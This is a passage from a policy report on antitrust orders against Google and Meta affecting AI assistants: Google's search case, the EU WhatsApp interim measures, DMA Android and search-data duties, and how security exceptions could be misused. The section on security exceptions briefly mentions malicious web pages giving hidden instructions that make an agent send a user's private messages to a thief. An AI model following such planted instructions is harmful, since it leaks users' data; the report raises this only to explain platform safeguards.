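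Some campaigners want a court to impose the limit instead. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices, so they do not need to define a market, and they cite company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. The plaintiffs in *Buist* also rely on executives' statements, but they want to stop the companies from slowing down together. The two cases don't necessarily conflict in law, because a company that obeys a court order has not made an agreement with its rivals. However, an order against the five defendants would not bind Moonshot, whose open-weight models would remain available to the defendants' customers.

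## What authorities order after finding a dominant firm

When a dominant firm has broken the law, a court or authority can restrict its contracts, make it share data or technology, or force it to sell a business. The orders that matter most for AI so far concern Google and Meta. Each authority found the company dominant in an older market, search for Google and messaging for Meta, and then wrote an order that covers AI chatbots, though nobody has found that either company dominates chatbots.

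### From search engines to Gemini

The US government sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, found that general search engines were a separate market. He excluded sites like Amazon and Expedia because they help only with shopping or travel, while Google and Bing cover the whole web and any subject. Google handled 89.2% of US searches in this market in 2020, and 94.9% of those on mobile devices.

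Mehta also had direct evidence of market power. A 2020 Google study indicated that the company would not lose search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse. A plaintiff accusing a chatbot developer of neglecting its users' safety would want a similar internal study.

Google broke the law by signing contracts that made it the exclusive default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers. It paid $26.3 billion for default placement in 2021, and about half of US searches came through places the contracts covered.

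Chatbots were not part of the market. In 2024 Mehta thought AI could not yet replace the work of crawling, indexing and ranking web pages. At the remedies hearings in spring 2025, an Apple executive testified that searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time, which he attributed to AI. Mehta left the market definition unchanged and treated chatbots as a nascent threat, meaning a product that is not yet a full substitute but might later weaken the monopoly. This had a precedent in 2001, when an appeals court ruled that Microsoft had illegally suppressed the Netscape browser to protect Windows, although browsers were not in the market for operating systems.

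Mehta's September 2025 order therefore covers the Gemini app as well as Google Search, Chrome and Google Assistant. For six years, Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute any of them. It must also give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on how people use its results, and AI developers that offer search could qualify. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome. He let it keep paying for placement because companies such as Mozilla depend on the money, but in December 2025 he limited default contracts to one year.

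Banning Google from paying to be the default search engine might not have hurt it. For example, if Google paid $20 billion a year for default placement and would lose $12 billion in annual revenue without it (both figures are invented), a ban would raise its profit by $8 billion a year.

### The appeal and the failed breakups

Both sides have appealed. Enforcers want the court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replies that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*,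 2026). They jointly asked the court to hear the appeals as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

If Google overturns the monopoly finding, the limits on its Gemini contracts will end too. Meanwhile, the parties disagree about what the order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that enforcers are demanding measures the judge never intended.

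Breakups have proved much harder to win than limits on contracts. In September 2026 another federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined to make Google sell its advertising-technology businesses, although she had found that it illegally monopolized digital advertising tools. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) argues that neither judge's remedy matched the offense. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies. The third is presumably the FTC's case against Meta, which failed before the judge had to consider a remedy.

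### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

On October 15, 2025, Meta changed the terms of the API that businesses use to reach customers on WhatsApp. The new terms banned general-purpose AI assistants, so that only Meta AI would remain. Verdict reports that the terms applied immediately to new assistants and from January 15, 2026 to those already on WhatsApp.

Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta for building Meta AI into WhatsApp. It alleged that WhatsApp dominated a market for consumer communication apps, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. The authority widened the case to cover the new terms and imposed temporary measures in December 2025. The European Commission's case covers the rest of the European Economic Area.

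In March 2026 Meta let its rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The European Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban, and on June 9 it gave Meta five working days to restore free access. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) distinguishes the market for consumer communication apps, which Meta appears to have dominated since at least January 2023, from the growing market for AI assistants, where the harm is threatened. Steptoe explains that the Commission inferred dominance from WhatsApp's large user base and from network effects, which make it hard for one person to leave while their friends stay.

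These findings are provisional. To impose interim measures, the Commission needs to show only an apparent violation and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. It has used this power twice since 2004, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. Ribera (2026) said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the market might tip before an ordinary investigation finished. The Commission issued its order less than eight months after Meta changed its terms, while the US government waited almost five years for its order against Google. The Meta order lasts until the Commission's final decision, or June 2029 at the latest.

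*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes Meta's objection that "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" can now use a paid product for free. The objection has some merit, since an access price based on cost would protect small rivals without subsidizing large ones. But the order only restores terms that Meta had offered, and those terms also help small assistants such as Luzia and Poke. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May.

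### Access to Android and to search data

The Commission used the Digital Markets Act against Google. It had already designated Android and Google Search as gatekeeper services under the Act, and in July 2026 it issued two binding decisions on what Google must do for rivals, including AI companies.

The first decision requires Google to open 11 Android features to other AI services. Around 60% of European mobile users have Android devices, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, and many of these features are available almost only to Gemini. Users will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice, let it see what is on the screen and have it carry out tasks in other apps. Google must provide this access for free by August 1, 2027, but has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

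The second decision concerns anonymized search data, which Google must start sharing in January 2027 at a price set by a formula. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) confirms that chatbots with search functions are eligible. Google's first offer had excluded them and removed 90% to 100% of unique queries, according to PPC Land. Rare queries are probably the most useful to a rival, because it can already work out what people want from common ones such as "weather Paris". The Knight-Georgetown Institute expects sharing to lower the barriers that Google's scale creates (*Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026)). Google has appealed (Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026)).

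The Commission had not designated any virtual assistant by mid-September 2026, although Constantin reports that European broadcasters asked it in March to designate Siri and others. The broadcasters want it to judge the assistants' importance case by case, as it did with the iPad's operating system. A designation would place duties on the assistant's developer. Without one, the act mainly affects assistants through the platforms they depend on.

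### How each type of order could affect safety spending

None of these orders requires Google or Meta to spend more on testing its own models. Any effect on what they or their rivals spend would come through profits, the number of rivals, how quickly newcomers can enter and who controls misuse. The table gives the most likely effects, though nobody has measured them.

| Order | Dominant firm's profits | Rivals | Speed of entry | Control over misuse |
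| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End exclusive deals | Lower if users switch | More chatbots on phones | Fast once the contracts end | Little change |
| Share data | Slowly lower | More search tools and chatbots | Slow, because rivals must build products with the data | Weaker, because more companies hold sensitive data |
| Open access | Lower if users switch | More assistants on the platform | Days if the connection exists, a year or more if not | Weaker unless someone screens the assistants |
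| Separate businesses | Divided between the companies | Often no new AI developer | Years | Divided between the companies |

Ending exclusivity can make developers compete more often for a place on a phone. With one-year contracts, they may compete five times in the period a five-year contract would have covered. A developer whose model needs five more weeks of testing might have only three before a phone maker's deadline. But a phone maker can examine a chatbot much more thoroughly than an ordinary user can, and it can demand better security before renewing the contract.

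Shorter contracts also let the phone maker punish carelessness sooner. If a placement earns a developer $100 million in profit a year and a scandal is equally likely at any time, the developer would still collect an average of $250 million after the scandal under a five-year contract, compared with $50 million under a one-year contract. The developer therefore has more to lose by neglecting safety under the shorter contract, as in Klein and Leffler's theory, unless frequent bidding has already given most of the profit to the phone maker.

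Data sharing is riskier when many companies receive the data. If each of ten recipients has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 18%. Screening that halves each company's risk lowers that chance to about 10%. If the screening also excludes seven of the ten, the chance falls to 3%, but there are seven fewer competitors. A data-sharing order most obviously leads to new spending on privacy and security, and does little to make anyone test whether a chatbot would help with weapons.

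An access order can directly raise safety spending if rivals have to pass a security test before they get access. Suppose a developer could protect its assistant against hidden instructions on web pages for €5 million, but would earn only €3 million in extra profit from careful customers. It would not do the work for that profit alone, but it would if it needed the protection to be certified for access to Android and that access was worth €20 million in profit.

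Opening WhatsApp or Android to more AI assistants may increase competition over features and price without adding a frontier developer, because a start-up can build an assistant on another company's model. It could still intensify the race to train the best model if the extra users helped an existing developer, such as OpenAI, pay for larger models.

Breaking up a company has similar limits. A sale of Chrome would have created an independent browser company, not another AI laboratory. Separating a laboratory from a profitable parent would have a larger effect, because the laboratory would lose money it used for both training and safety. It might then launch sooner to earn revenue, or train smaller models that needed less testing. Either outcome is unlikely for now, given the agencies' record in court.

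### Security exceptions and how firms can misuse them

Opening a platform can be dangerous. For example, a malicious web page could cause an assistant that operates other apps to send someone's private messages to a thief. The Digital Markets Act therefore lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system, as long as the gatekeeper justifies them.

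But the gatekeeper also profits from keeping rivals out. Suppose a rival assistant would be worth €30 million to users and cause €4 million in expected harm. A €1 million security test would cut the expected harm to €1 million.

| Choice | Net benefit to users after the cost of the test | Gatekeeper's loss of profit to the rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open access without a test | €26 million | €10 million |
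| Require the test | €28 million | €10 million |
| Keep the rival out | €0 | €0 |

The gatekeeper benefits most from keeping the rival out, and it can truthfully say that this is the most secure choice. The proportionality requirement is meant to stop it from using that argument to exclude the rival when a less restrictive measure would prevent most of the harm.

The orders against Google and Meta give this judgment to different people.

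| Order | Who decides whether a rival is safe enough |
| --- | --- |
| US search data | Government enforcers, advised by a technical committee |
| EU search data | Google, which may assess serious security and privacy risks before sharing |
| EU Android features | Google and outside certifiers, for the five most sensitive features |
| EU WhatsApp access | Nobody applies a new test, because the old terms return |

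The US arrangement leaves Google the least room to use security as a pretext for withholding data. A competitor that wants the data has to meet security standards that the enforcers approve, accept audits and pose no risk to national security. The enforcers gain nothing if a qualified rival fails, although they may know less than Google about how thieves could use the data.

The Android decision gives Google more influence by letting it set eligibility conditions for five features, including screen automation, in which an assistant operates an app as a person would. The conditions must be objective, and Google can't add commercial requirements. Google must publish the final conditions by May 1, 2027, and each assessment must finish within four weeks.

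Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticizes this part of the decision. The restricted features are among the most valuable to a rival, and Google approves the outside certifiers and can revoke certificates. One condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is hard for the Commission to check. Another requires advanced reasoning abilities, which would exclude a simple assistant even if it were perfectly safe. Google may also suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm, but the decision does not say how strong that evidence must be.

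The Commission was much stricter with Apple in an earlier decision about connecting other companies' products to iPhones. It held that the act's exception covered the integrity of the system, not security or data protection in general, and that Apple could not exclude others merely because it didn't trust them. *Keeping the Gate* suggests that the Commission now sees AI agents as riskier than connected devices. That would be a sensible reason for a different rule, since a hijacked agent can act in many apps at once, but it makes independent certifiers more important.

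Google says the European Commission's two July decisions will weaken "vital security protections on Android" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). It also objects that the search data it must share will not be anonymous enough. Another analysis from Wolters Kluwer reports that the final decision added a requirement to process the data in a segregated environment, and that the Commission considers the remaining risk of identifying users insignificant. Google has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its warning may still be right, and it knows Android better than the Commission does.

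An authority can look for signs that Google's safety conditions are a pretext. As with a cloud supplier's conditions, they would be more convincing if the company's own model, here Gemini, had to pass the same tests. A history of real attacks would also support them, but a concern that Google first raised when a rival became popular would look suspicious.

The WhatsApp case shows how a firm's own behavior can weaken its defense. The Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta had meanwhile agreed to readmit the same assistants for a fee. That offer fits a concern about capacity, since a fee could pay for extra servers, but it would not have made a dangerous assistant safe.

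### When a court or authority finds no dominance

A company without market power can generally choose its own prices, customers and release dates, provided it does not coordinate these choices with rivals. Under US law, it can still be liable if it uses illegal means and comes dangerously close to gaining a monopoly. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act can also impose duties on a gatekeeper that no one has found dominant.

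A developer that is not dominant has more freedom to choose its customers, which can help safety. Suppose a developer's model is unusually good at finding software flaws, and the developer sells access only to security companies it has vetted. If it is not dominant, competition law will rarely require it to explain why it turned down a rival that wanted the model for its own product. If it is dominant in Europe, the rival could complain of an illegal refusal to supply, and the developer might have to prove that the restriction was necessary. US courts are more reluctant to make even a monopolist deal with its rivals.

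The same developer could also cut its testing from eight weeks to two, and antitrust law would not stop it. A legal duty to take care would have to come from safety regulation, liability or consumer protection law, which can apply whatever the developer's market share. A finding of dominance would not create that duty, because a dominant firm that tests its models badly has not necessarily harmed competition.

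Market definition can therefore determine whether a cautious developer has to defend its caution in court. Developer A, in the earlier example, had 60% of frontier sales but only 20% of sales of all models. If the market included all models, A could probably refuse to supply a rival it considered careless without any antitrust risk. If it included only frontier models, A's lawyers might advise it to write down its safety criteria before turning anyone away.
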